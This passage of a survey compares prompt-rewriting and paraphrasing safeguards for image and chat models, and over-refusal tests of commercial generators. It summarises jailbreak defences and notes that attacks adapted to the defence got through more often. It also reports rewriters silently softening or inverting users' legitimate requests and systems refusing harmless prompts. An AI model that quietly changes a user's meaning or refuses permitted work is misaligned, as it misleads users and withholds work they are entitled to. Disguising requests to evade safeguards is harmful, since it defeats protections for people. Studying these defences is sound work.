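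The factor of 20 makes safety count far more than closeness in the formula. Two unrelated sentences have vectors at roughly a right angle, or 1.57 radians. A candidate whose estimated risk is 0.13, only 0.08 above the limit, receives a penalty of 1.6, so it would lose to a harmless sentence that had nothing to do with the request. The language model seldom proposes anything so unrelated, so its instructions do much more than the formula to keep the rewrite on the user's subject.

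### The total variation argument

Lee and colleagues support their design with a result from probability theory. A generator draws different pictures from the same prompt, so each prompt has a probability distribution over pictures. A safeguard changes this distribution. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is the largest change in the probability of any set of pictures. If 60% of the old pictures contain blood and 20% of the new ones do, the distance is at least 0.4.

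Now suppose that a classifier gives every picture a risk score between 0 and 1. Let $u_0(x)$ be the average score for prompt $x$ before the safeguard and $u_1(x)$ the average after it. The averages cannot differ by more than the total variation distance, so

$$u_1(x) \geq u_0(x) - \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Any safeguard must change the distribution by at least 0.55 to reduce a prompt's average risk from 0.60 to 0.05. A prompt that starts at 0.03 needs no change. Lee and colleagues conclude from this that a safeguard should leave safe prompts alone and reserve its changes for risky ones.

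The inequality is correct, and the paper describes it as elementary. It sets a minimum for how much the pictures must change, but no maximum. A rewriter that replaced a bloody operation with a bowl of fruit would satisfy it just as well as one that removed only the blood. Total variation also treats all differences between pictures alike, so it can't distinguish the loss of a weapon from the loss of the main subject. The argument is a good reason to leave safe prompts unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to the others.

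### All four on the same prompts

Lee and colleagues also ran the three earlier rewriters, which makes their study the best available comparison. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and three sets of unsafe prompts: 8,000 from CoProV2, 4,703 from I2P and 932 from a collection called Unsafe Diffusion. For harmless prompts they took 3,000 captions from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The first three columns of figures give the share of inappropriate pictures, again according to Q16 and NudeNet:

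| Rewriter | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | COCO captions left unchanged | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | Does not apply | 33.42 |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 25.9% | 28.49 |
| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 97.7% | 33.36 |

Of the earlier designs, IPR let through about half as many inappropriate pictures as VALOR, but it rewrote 45% of the harmless captions, compared with less than 8% for VALOR. POSI did worst overall, since it rewrote three quarters of the harmless captions and was not meaningfully safer than VALOR. That is understandable, because POSI learned only from toxic prompts and has no option to leave a prompt unchanged. SPOT did best on every measure in the table.

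At these rates, SPOT would alter about 225 of the 9,800 harmless prompts in the invented service, VALOR 745, IPR 4,420 and POSI 7,260. The filter in that example wrongly flagged 294. A rewriter that runs on every prompt can therefore affect many more innocent users than a filter does, even if it never refuses anyone. Some systems that block prompts also affect many harmless ones. GuardT2I refused 32.9% of the same captions, and Latent Guard refused 13.5%.

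*SPOT* reports in its abstract that its method reduces inappropriate pictures by 14.2% to 44.4% relative to strong competing methods. The rates in its main results give a wider range. Compared with the best competitor on each prompt set and generator, the reduction is between about 14% (from 7% of pictures to 6%) and 60% (from 5% to 2%). Rounding alone could change these percentages substantially because the rates are so low, so the absolute differences of one to five percentage points are easier to interpret.

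The comparison calls for caution. Lee and colleagues were testing their own system against its rivals, and VALOR did much worse in their tests than in its developers' tests, though some of the prompts and detectors differed. Their I2P set also appears to include the thousands of prompts used to train POSI and IPR, which would inflate those two rewriters' results on it. The 97.7% is close to a best case, because COCO captions describe scenes such as people at a beach or a cat on a chair and contain little of the borderline material, like operations and battlefields, that is most likely to cause errors in a safety check. In fact, the instructions for SPOT's image judge define a safe picture partly as one suitable for a "COCO-style dataset".

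### Whether the rest of the request survives

According to the study's main text, SPOT's language model has instructions to keep the subjects, composition, background and style and to edit only unsafe cues. But the full instructions also require it to replace anything that creates a "dark mood", including ghosts and haunted settings. Their highest priority is that the new prompt must describe a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" fit for very young children, whatever the original atmosphere.

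Such a rule makes sense for a children's app. In general use, it would exclude much of what people legitimately want from pictures, including harmless ones such as an illustration for a ghost story or a sombre image for a war memorial. One of the study's examples begins with xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood, a subject that a journalist or teacher might need. Given disguised versions of this prompt, SPOT kept the wall and the neighbourhood but produced murals, including one that celebrates diversity and unity, the opposite of the original meaning.

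SPOT is not alone in this. Among the examples that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a bad apple becomes a normal apple, veins that form a rose become branches, and a "night of despair" becomes an "evening of happiness". None of the originals is obviously harmful. POSI learned the lesson well, as some of its published rewrites show:

| The user asked for | POSI's version |
|---|---|
| A wine bottle and a skull made of smoke | A beautiful wine bottle inspired by a fairy tale |
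| A woman crying beside her dead husband, a knight | A woman embracing her knight |
| A well-known YouTuber yelling at a bucket | The YouTuber "energetically expressing himself" |
| An armed robbery seen by the shop's cat | Someone having a friendly interaction with the cat |

These examples limit what we can conclude from the 18 and 19 accepted prompts. DALL·E 3 and Midjourney returned pictures where they had previously refused, but the acceptance counts don't measure how many users would have recognised the result as what they had asked for. VALOR's instructions for sexual and violent content carry a similar risk, because they forbid the words "blood", "drug" and "suicide" in the rewritten prompt and recommend fantasy metaphors and abstract symbols. The teacher who wanted the First World War field hospital would probably not get it from any of the four if the prompt triggered a rewrite.

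The automatic scores don't show how serious the problem is. On harmful prompts, BLIP and CLIP scores should fall when the picture leaves out the gore that the user requested, which the developer wants, but also when it leaves out the user's cat, which nobody wants. POSI's 12% drop could come from either kind of loss. On harmless prompts, SPOT changed only 2.3% of the captions, so its CLIP score of 33.36 mainly confirms that it seldom intervenes and measures very little of the quality of its rewrites.

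A better test would divide each harmful prompt into the parts that the service allows and the parts it forbids, then count how many of the allowed parts appear in the picture. *AtelierEval* did something similar for ordinary prompts, using lists of yes-or-no requirements. The SPOT paper acknowledges that some conflicts have no good solution, because the unsafe content can't be separated from the main point of the request.

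### When the rewriter and the judge are related

A safety check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the rewriter. For POSI and IPR, the more immediate worry is the one that also arose with VPO, since Q16 served both as the teacher and as one of the examiners. Both groups therefore repeated their tests with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, which had no part in the training. On the 300 I2P prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures was:

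| Rewriter | Q16 or NudeNet | Multi-Headed Safety Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 25% |
| POSI | 24% | 13% |
| IPR 3B, one round | 18% | 14% |
| IPR 3B, three rounds | 13% | 11% |

Both rewriters still cut the share of inappropriate pictures roughly in half, so they had not merely learned to get pictures past Q16. But most of IPR's advantage over POSI disappeared. IPR was slightly worse after one round and only two percentage points better after three. It kept a clearer lead on the template prompts, with 20% inappropriate pictures against POSI's 26%. The rates also depend heavily on the classifier, since either half or a quarter of the same unprotected generator's pictures were classed as inappropriate.

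In IPR, one model both decides whether a picture is acceptable and writes the new prompt, so an error in the decision affects both steps. SPOT divides the work between two models, but one of them, SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, appears from its name to be a safety-trained relative of the other, the Qwen model that writes and scores the candidates. In a test on 1,000 unsafe prompts, the two models' risk scores had a correlation of 0.75. This could be because the models make the same mistakes or because both were usually right.

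Two results count against the worry about shared blind spots. The final figures for SPOT come from Q16 and NudeNet, which had no role in its decisions. When Lee and colleagues used Llama models as the rewriter and kept SafeQwen as the judge, the share of inappropriate pictures stayed between 3% and 8%, depending on the prompts and the size of the model. SPOT's results don't seem to require a rewriter from the same family as the judge, and using one doesn't seem to undermine them.

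SPOT's judge has a more obvious bias, towards rejection. Its instructions are to answer "unsafe" whenever it isn't completely sure that a picture is suitable for toddlers. When Lee and colleagues generated pictures from the 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them, only 4.4% met SPOT's standard, although Q16 and NudeNet flag only about half of such pictures. At least 45% of the pictures must therefore have failed SPOT's check even though neither of the other detectors flagged them. This strict standard helps explain both the low rates of inappropriate pictures and the cheerful murals.

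An operator can reduce the changes to prompts by raising Lee and colleagues' limit of 0.05, but higher limits also allowed more sexual and violent content. The limit does not affect the instruction to brighten every scene, which an operator would have to rewrite separately.

### Changing the picture instead

*SafeEditor* (2025) argues against rewriting prompts because doing so ignores the final image. It leaves the prompt unchanged and edits the image instead. The objection applies fully to POSI, which doesn't examine images after training. It applies less to the three later designs, which all examine at least some images but use the results in different ways.

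IPR makes the most use of a faulty picture, because its rewriter receives the picture and can respond to what is wrong with it, for example by adding a park to the puppy prompt that produced a violent picture. VALOR adds the same kind of phrase about style whatever the fault. SPOT never passes the judge's verdict to its rewriter and restarts the search from the original prompt. If the language model rates the original prompt as safe, the search selects it again, because an unchanged prompt scores zero and no rewrite can score better. SPOT then depends on the generator producing a better picture by chance.

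Even IPR resolves only half of the objection, because it can detect a fault in the picture but can correct it only by changing the prompt, and the generator then draws an entirely new picture. The user may lose a face, a composition or a colour that had nothing to do with the problem. An image editor that painted over a wound could, in principle, leave everything else unchanged. Editing would be most useful when a harmless prompt accidentally produces a fault in the picture. It would help much less when the harmful content is the subject, since little would remain after the edit. Like IPR, editing also requires the system to create the harmful picture first, which a service might prefer to avoid for the worst categories.

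### Cost and delay

POSI should need the least computation of the four designs, because it runs a language model once and generates no additional pictures. IPR probably needs the most, because with three rounds it can generate four pictures for a single request, and the vision-language model has to examine three of them. Its developers acknowledge that the extra computation is the method's main limitation.

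In a test with only 20 prompts, VALOR added 0.575 to 2.54 seconds per prompt, depending on the language model and the generator. SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.58 seconds with the larger SDXL, including the time to generate the picture. Most of its speed comes from the text score, which takes little compute. When Lee and colleagues used the image judge throughout the search, the times rose to 1.93 and 2.51 seconds. They measured SPOT as 22% faster than VALOR and 61% faster than IPR.

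The absolute times in the two studies are not comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used older A100 processors and Lee and colleagues used H100s. Both studies also timed small generators that draw a picture in a fraction of the time many commercial systems need. With a slower generator, the number of pictures per request would affect the total time more than the rewriter's speed, and SPOT's average of 1.78 attempts would nearly double the time needed to handle a harmful prompt. VALOR's average delay should be lower in ordinary use than in a test full of harmful prompts, since it calls the language model only for prompts it flags.

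## Experiments on rewriting before text generation

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied rewriting on real user requests from WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They selected non-toxic English conversations that had at least three turns and in which the user seemed dissatisfied with an answer. Nearly four fifths of the roughly 4,900 conversations they analysed were about software, and the rest were about writing, technology or mathematics.

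For each conversation, the researchers gave a rewriter the prompt that had led to the disappointing answer, along with the earlier turns. The rewriter decided how much the prompt needed to change, listed what to improve and what it had to assume about the user's aims, and wrote a new version. A chatbot then answered the new prompt. GPT-4o compared the new and original endings of the conversation on a five-point scale, with the two in random order.

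| Rewriter | Chatbot that answered | New answer judged better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% |
| Ministral 3B | Ministral 3B | 42.6% |
| Ministral 3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% |

When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompt and answered it, the new answer beat the original answer in 73% to 87% of cases, depending on the subject. Small models' rewrites did much better when GPT-4o answered them, so Sarkar and colleagues conclude that a small model can be a good rewriter.

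The same rows show how much the result depends on the chatbot. The original answers came from whatever model the user had been talking to, and the study doesn't report how GPT-4o would have answered the original prompts, so some of the 79.6% is probably due to a better chatbot. The researchers had also picked answers that users disliked, so a second attempt at the same prompt might often have beaten the original too. The study is decent evidence that rewriting plus a strong model can improve a conversation that is going badly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

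GPT-4o was also judging its own answers in the best-performing row. As a check, five of the researchers rated 100 of the comparisons, with at least two ratings for each. They rated 23% as ties, which GPT-4o never did. On the rest, the human and GPT-4o ratings agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### What the rewriter had to assume

The raters found that the rewriter had made assumptions in 74 of the 100 conversations and considered these assumptions very plausible in 65% of those cases. For example, GPT-4o assumed that one user had the 2016 version of Excel and that another wanted a step-by-step guide. The study's conclusion links plausible assumptions to better answers, but its results section reports no clear correlation between the two.

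More context seemed to help. GPT-4o's win rate was 78% in conversations with fewer than five turns and 83% in longer ones, and the smaller GPT-4o mini's rose from 68% to 81%. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation the model should ask the user a question instead of guessing.

The raters judged that 74% of the rewrites strongly preserved the user's intent, 21% preserved it somewhat and 5% did worse. Most of the poor scores came from writing tasks with explicit or inappropriate requests. The rewriter was instructed to keep the user's intent, but its own content rules led it to produce an acceptable request, often with a completely different meaning. One losing rewrite was based on the assumption that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". Here too, the rewriter softened requests although the aim was only a better answer. Softening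 would presumably be more common in ordinary traffic, since the researchers had started from conversations without toxic content.

### Follow-up questions

Some chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a user asks which wine goes with roast lamb, then types "and for children?" A search engine that receives only those three words will look for pages about children. A language model therefore rewrites the follow-up as a full question, such as "Which drinks go with roast lamb for children?" IBM's *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the task as writing an equivalent question that can be understood by itself.

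Sending the whole conversation to the search engine is simpler but works badly. In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) found that it often returned the same passages repeatedly. They tested three search engines on 110 human-written conversations and measured the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first five results. Rewriting the user's last message, rather than searching for it as typed, raised this share from 0.20 to 0.25 for a keyword engine, from 0.30 to 0.37 for one that compares vectors, and from 0.49 to 0.52 for Elser, the best of the three.

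The gains are modest partly because only 120 of the 675 later questions depended on earlier turns. Even with rewriting, Elser found a share of 0.42 for those 120 questions, compared with 0.89 for the questions that opened a conversation.

An input filter has the same problem as the search engine. If it receives only "and for children?", it has almost nothing to evaluate and will probably pass the words regardless of what came before them. If it receives only the rewritten question, it evaluates the rewriter's guess. From the same three words, the rewriter could also have written "Which wine goes with roast lamb for children?", which a filter might classify as a plan to serve alcohol to minors. If the user did mean wine, the version with "drinks" would hide that from the filter.

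Stricter instructions don't fully solve the problem. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system whose rewriter may use earlier turns only to resolve ambiguity and may not add new concepts. This restriction should prevent wild guesses, but in the dinner example it arguably favours the worse version, because the conversation had mentioned wine and not drinks in general. A rewrite can also lose information about how the conversation went. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) points out that the order of the turns and who wrote them may determine whether the user accepted a suggestion or merely acknowledged it. A filter that reads the whole conversation would avoid both problems, but it would have more text to process and more words that could trigger it.

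In this kind of system, the rewritten question may never reach the model that writes the answer. In the tests by Katsis and colleagues, that model received the user's question, the earlier turns and the passages the search had found. A filter that checked only the rewritten question would then approve text that the answering model doesn't receive.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

People sometimes alter a harmful request so that a chatbot's safety training no longer catches it. A second model can paraphrase every prompt before the chatbot receives it, in the hope that the ordinary meaning survives and the alteration doesn't. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried this with ChatGPT as the paraphraser and three small chatbots. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

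| Chatbot | Altered requests | Altered requests, paraphrased | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing brought the rate at which Vicuna and Guanaco answered harmful requests back to about the rate for plain requests, but no lower. Alpaca had so little safety training that it answered nearly all plain harmful requests, so paraphrasing could do little to help. Its rate fell slightly because ChatGPT, which wrote the paraphrases, sometimes refused, and Alpaca then received the refusal instead of the request.

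Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, a mistake that Sarkar and colleagues also saw in their rewriters. Because of these drawbacks, Jain and colleagues thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector had flagged, the same conditional rewriting that VALOR used for images two years later.

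A later evaluation is much less favourable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, compared eleven defences on six small open models, using harmful requests that nobody had disguised. These are some of the results for a defence called Self-Paraphrase:

| Chatbot | Harmful requests accepted, without → with paraphrasing | Ordinary requests refused outright, without → with |
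|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 24.1% | 1.6% → 5.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% → 21.0% | 2.8% → 7.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 31.5% | 1.6% → 5.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% → 31.2% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 31.5% → 30.2% | 2.8% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% → 19.1% | 1.6% → 3.2% |

Five of the six models accepted more harmful requests with the paraphrasing defence than without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent, which would explain why the defence didn't help but not why the models accepted more harmful requests. One possible reason is that milder wording removed the cues that make a model refuse, but the study didn't test this.

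The two studies don't contradict each other. Paraphrasing can remove the disguise from a harmful request, but most harmful requests to an ordinary service may well be undisguised. The choice of paraphraser probably matters too. ChatGPT sometimes refused harmful requests itself when paraphrasing, whereas in Self-Paraphrase, as the name suggests, the small models had to rewrite their own prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also say Self-Paraphrase causes few refusals of harmless requests, but their figures are mixed. Outright refusals of ordinary requests rose on four models and stayed the same on two. Outright refusals of harmless requests containing sensitive words rose on three models and fell on three.

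The loss of accuracy was far larger than in 2023. Llama's score on mathematical word problems fell from 81% to 64%. On a test of whether answers follow exact instructions, its score fell from 75% to 18%, while Mistral and Qwen2 both fell from just over 50% to 19%. If a paraphrase leaves out a word limit, even a good answer will fail such a test. Language models had the same weakness when they wrote image prompts in *AtelierEval*.

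### Guessing the request from the answer

Back-translation applies the rewriting to the chatbot's answer instead of the user's prompt. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, describe the steps:

1. The chatbot answers the original prompt, but the user doesn't see the answer yet. If it is a refusal, the process ends there.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request could have led to it. If several requests are possible, it gives the most harmful one.
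3. The chatbot receives the guessed request as if it were new.
4. If the chatbot refuses the guess, the service refuses the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets the first answer, unchanged.

The guessed request is based on the answer, so it should contain little of whatever disguised the original. The method also avoids a drawback of ordinary paraphrasing, because any answer the user receives is a response to the user's own words. The four arrangements for image services instead generate from the rewritten prompt whenever they rewrite one.

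A bad guess can cause an over-refusal, however. In the dinner example, an answer that mentions both wine and children might lead the second model to the worse reading, especially since it has instructions to choose the most harmful one. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate how well the guess explains the answer:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(o_i \mid s', o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

Here $o_1$ to $o_N$ are the first $N$ tokens of the answer, $s'$ is the guessed request, and $P$ is the probability that the chatbot gives to each token. If $\ell$ is below a threshold, the guess doesn't fit the answer, so the service ignores the guess and returns the answer.

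The researchers tested the method on altered versions of 50 harmful requests. With Vicuna 13B, the defence success rate rose from 4–8% to 94–98% when the alterations did not take the defence into account. When they did, the rate was 56%, compared with 4% for paraphrasing. These rates overstate how well the defence worked, because GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and any score below 10, even a 9, counted as a success.

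Back-translation lowered the quality scores of answers to harmless requests, partly through wrong refusals. On a scale from 1 to 10, the score fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5 and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. Without the check on the guess, Vicuna's score would have been 6.11, with no gain in safety. The average time for a harmless prompt rose from 42 to 87 seconds, or to only 50 seconds if the chatbot stopped after the first 20 tokens of its second answer. Zhang and colleagues later tested eleven defences, including paraphrasing but not back-translation, so these results for older chatbots have not had the same check.

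### What guardrail software checks

Companies that sell or publish filters for text systems usually call them guardrails, and most of their documentation describes a check on the user's own message. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Flows* describes input checks that run on users' messages "before they get further processed", and the standard self-check in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* also receives the user's input. Adobe's *Guardrails*, from May 2026, places the input check for its ColdFusion software before the document search. One Drupal filter for websites compares only the last chat message with a pattern, so in the dinner example it would check only "and for children?".

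The British government's chatbot, a working service, looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers in the user's question "at first input" and rejects the question if it finds any, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, from April 2026, also describes a language model that checks the question for attempts to get around the safeguards, and another check on the finished answer. Neither document mentions rewriting the question. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes an alternative to blocking, in which a language model sorts questions by intent and chooses a way to respond. The response can help the user ask something clearer or offer another way forward when the service can't meet the request.

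Other products let the developer choose which text to check. *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that AWS's filter can assess any text at any point in an application, and NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* describes a way to run checks without generating an answer. A developer could use either to check the original question, the rewritten one or both. NVIDIA also has a research assistant with separate checks for the whole system and for the agents inside it. If the system rewrites a question before passing it to an agent, the agent's check would presumably apply to the rewritten version.

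Guardrails from Drupal and NVIDIA can change a message as well as pass or block it, so the filter is also a rewriter. The developer then has to decide whether to run another check on the changed text.

### Which findings apply to image generators

The results for paraphrasing depend on whether the chatbot can refuse while it answers. Many image generators can't refuse and draw whatever the text describes, so the closest comparison in the 2023 experiment is Alpaca, for which paraphrasing did almost nothing. With such a generator, any protection from rewriting has to come from a refusal by the rewriter, a change in the content or a filter. A chat model that can refuse before it calls an image tool is closer to Vicuna, but only until it passes the prompt to the tool.

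A chatbot can also refuse part of a request, answer the rest and explain what it left out, whereas an image service that softens a prompt returns a complete image. Because of this difference, the rates of harmful answers in these studies are a poor guide to the rates of harmful images.

The findings about the rewriter itself should also apply to image generation, because the rewriter does much the same work there. For example, people also send follow-ups when they edit pictures in a conversation. "The same, but at night" gives a filter as little information as "and for children?", and the chat model has to turn it into a full prompt before a separate image generator can use it.

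Back-translation could work for images if a model described the picture and a filter or chat model judged the description. Like an output filter, it might catch harmful pictures that came from harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues tested back-translation only on text. An image service would have to generate each picture before deciding whether to refuse.

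## Outside tests of commercial image generators

Outside testers can measure how often a commercial image generator refuses prompts, and with DALL·E 3 they could also compare the original prompt with the rewritten one. In the most thorough of these tests, the systems refused between 2% and 52% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts. None of the tests isolates the effect of rewriting, because the testers couldn't reliably turn off the rewriter without changing anything else.

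### DALL·E 3 prompts before and after rewriting

*Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested DALL·E 3 with openly violent and sexual requests. Language models wrote 500 of each kind in English, and ChatGPT translated them into Dutch. DALL·E 3's programming interface returned the rewritten prompt with each picture, so Pladet could score the original and rewritten prompts with Perspective API, a classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit. The classifier estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text threatening or sexually explicit, for example.

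| Prompts | Refused | Median score, original | Median score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, sexual | 95% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Dutch, sexual | 94% | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| English, violent | 45% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Dutch, violent | 66% | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The fall is largest for English sexual prompts, but it is based on only about 26 rewritten texts from 500 prompts, because DALL·E 3 returned a rewritten prompt only when it accepted the request. The two medians may also cover different prompts. The script that Pladet printed for the violent prompts scores every original prompt in its data file, but scores a rewritten prompt only where one exists. If the file included refused requests, the "before" median includes those prompts and the "after" median does not, and the refused prompts were probably more explicit.

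The rise for Dutch violent prompts may be due more to the classifier than to the rewriter. The Dutch prompts were translations of the English ones, which had a median of 0.19, yet they scored as far less threatening. Pladet suggests that the classifier has difficulty with Dutch. The cause may be that the printed script labels every text as English, including the Dutch prompts. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists Dutch among the supported languages, so the correct label might have given higher scores. DALL·E 3 had translated the rewritten prompts into English, which the classifier could process properly. Their score of 0.14 would be a fall compared with the English originals.

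Even in English, the threat score is an awkward measure of how violent a picture is. It is based on whether the text expresses an intention to hurt someone, which a description of a battle may not. Pladet also graded the pictures by hand, from 0 for no violence to 5 for extreme violence. Rewriting had roughly halved the median threat score of the text, but of the 273 pictures that DALL·E 3 made from English violent prompts, 31% still received one of the top two grades and 32% had no violence.

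The thesis also compares how well the pictures matched the original prompts, using the median CLIP similarity. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which doesn't rewrite prompts, served as the comparison:

| Prompts | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English, violent | 0.257 | 0.263 |
| English, sexual | 0.236 | 0.243 |
| Dutch, violent | 0.184 | 0.240 |
| Dutch, sexual | 0.188 | 0.240 |

Pladet attributes DALL·E 3's lower scores to rewriting and translation, and suggests a trade-off between safety and fidelity. The differences on English prompts are too small to be strong evidence for this, and the two generators also differ in many other ways and accepted different prompts. The gap on Dutch prompts is larger, but the measure favours Stable Diffusion because Pladet scored the pictures with the same version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses to encode prompts. If CLIP encodes a Dutch sentence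 wrongly, Stable Diffusion draws the wrong scene and still gets a good score. DALL·E 3 could translate the sentence correctly, draw the right scene and score worse. This seems to have happened with the violent prompts, because 90% of Stable Diffusion's pictures from the Dutch versions contained no violence, compared with 63% from the English ones.

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, also studied DALL·E 3 from the outside. They found evidence that its checks ran after prompt rewriting. In 33 accepted prompts, the rewriting cut a harm score by a median of 84%.

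Pladet's scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI has retired DALL·E 3 for developers, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API. After that, nobody will be able to rescore even the saved prompts with the same classifier, for instance to see what scores the Dutch prompts would have received with the right language label. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses the closure to draw wider lessons about the tools researchers rely on for measurement.

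### How OVERT tests for over-refusal

All of Pladet's requests were meant to be harmful, so they can't measure how often a system refuses harmless ones. *OVERT*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduces a benchmark that can. (This is a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who built VPO.) The benchmark contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones, in nine categories such as privacy, copyright, self-harm and violence.

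The harmless prompts went through several steps:

1. The researchers took harmless questions that language models tend to refuse from WildGuardMix, an existing collection. GPT-4o sorted them into the nine categories.
2. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned the questions into requests for pictures and wrote variations. A question about James Bond's driving licence number, for example, became a request for a picture of his driving record.
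3. For violence and discrimination, the existing questions were too mild or too silly to cause refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts. One asks for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.
4. Gemini judged whether each prompt was really harmless. It had turned a question about what forgery is into a request to show someone forging a signature on a cheque, which the researchers regard as harmful.
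5. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon 7B, an openly available model, and kept the prompts that it refused often enough.

Because Gemini had both written and judged the prompts, two of the researchers checked 100 from each category. They agreed with 92.6% to 100% of Gemini's "harmless" labels, depending on the category. Agreement was lowest for self-harm, so a few of the refusals in that category may have been correct.

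To build the harmful set, the researchers drew 200 harmless prompts from each category and had Gemini change them as little as possible to make them harmful. For example, a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth* became a photograph of a murder scene with a similar dagger. Human reviewers checked 200 of the altered prompts and found that 4.5% were safe. The researchers left out prompts disguised to get past a filter, so the benchmark measures how systems handle plain requests.

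Choosing prompts that Chameleon refused makes the test efficient, but the refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use. They also can't be compared freely between categories, because the selection rule varied. In five of the nine categories, the researchers kept a prompt if Chameleon refused it at least once in eight attempts. For illegal activities, they kept a prompt only if Chameleon refused it all eight times. A system that refuses more prompts in that category may not be stricter about crime, because those prompts were already more likely to be refused.

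### Refusals by system

Cheng and colleagues tested four generators, including DALL·E 3, which they accessed through both the developer API and the web version in ChatGPT. They used 100 prompts per category for the web version and about 200 for the others. They counted an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out picture as a refusal. They classified the remaining pictures as harmful or harmless by a majority vote of three vision-language models. A "safe response" to a harmful prompt is either a refusal or a picture classified as harmless.

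| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, web version | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Refusal rates varied widely by topic. FLUX1.1 Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 3% of those about public information, such as an organisation's phone number. The researchers attribute this to its image filter, which looks for sexual, violent and similar content. They had set the filter to its strictest level, so a customer with a looser setting would presumably see fewer refusals. Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts related to sex, a category that includes a school nurse handing out leaflets on safe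 sex.

To describe the relation between safety and over-refusal, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It compares the order of a set of items on two measures:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means that both measures rank the items in the same order. Cheng and colleagues report 0.898 and conclude that safer systems also tend to refuse more harmless prompts.

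That figure probably comes from 20 points, because their chart shows each of the five systems once for each of four broad groups of categories. The relation is weaker if one ranks only the five averages in the table. The rank differences are then 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7$$

The main exception to this correlation is DALL·E 3's API, which refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and gave more safe responses to harmful ones. Some of the correlation comes from the design of the test, because each harmful prompt is a slightly altered harmless one, and a filter that reacts to a word they share will refuse both.

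The safety figures depend heavily on whether the judges have the prompt. For the figures in the table, they had both the prompt and the picture. When they had only the picture, Stable Diffusion's rate of safe responses rose from 19.5% to 70.7%, and the DALL·E 3 API's rose from 67.4% to 89.9%. For example, a picture of people studying plans at a table looks harmless without the prompt saying that they are planning a crime. Whether such a picture is harmful by itself is partly a matter of policy, and an output filter that checks only the pixels would usually let it through.

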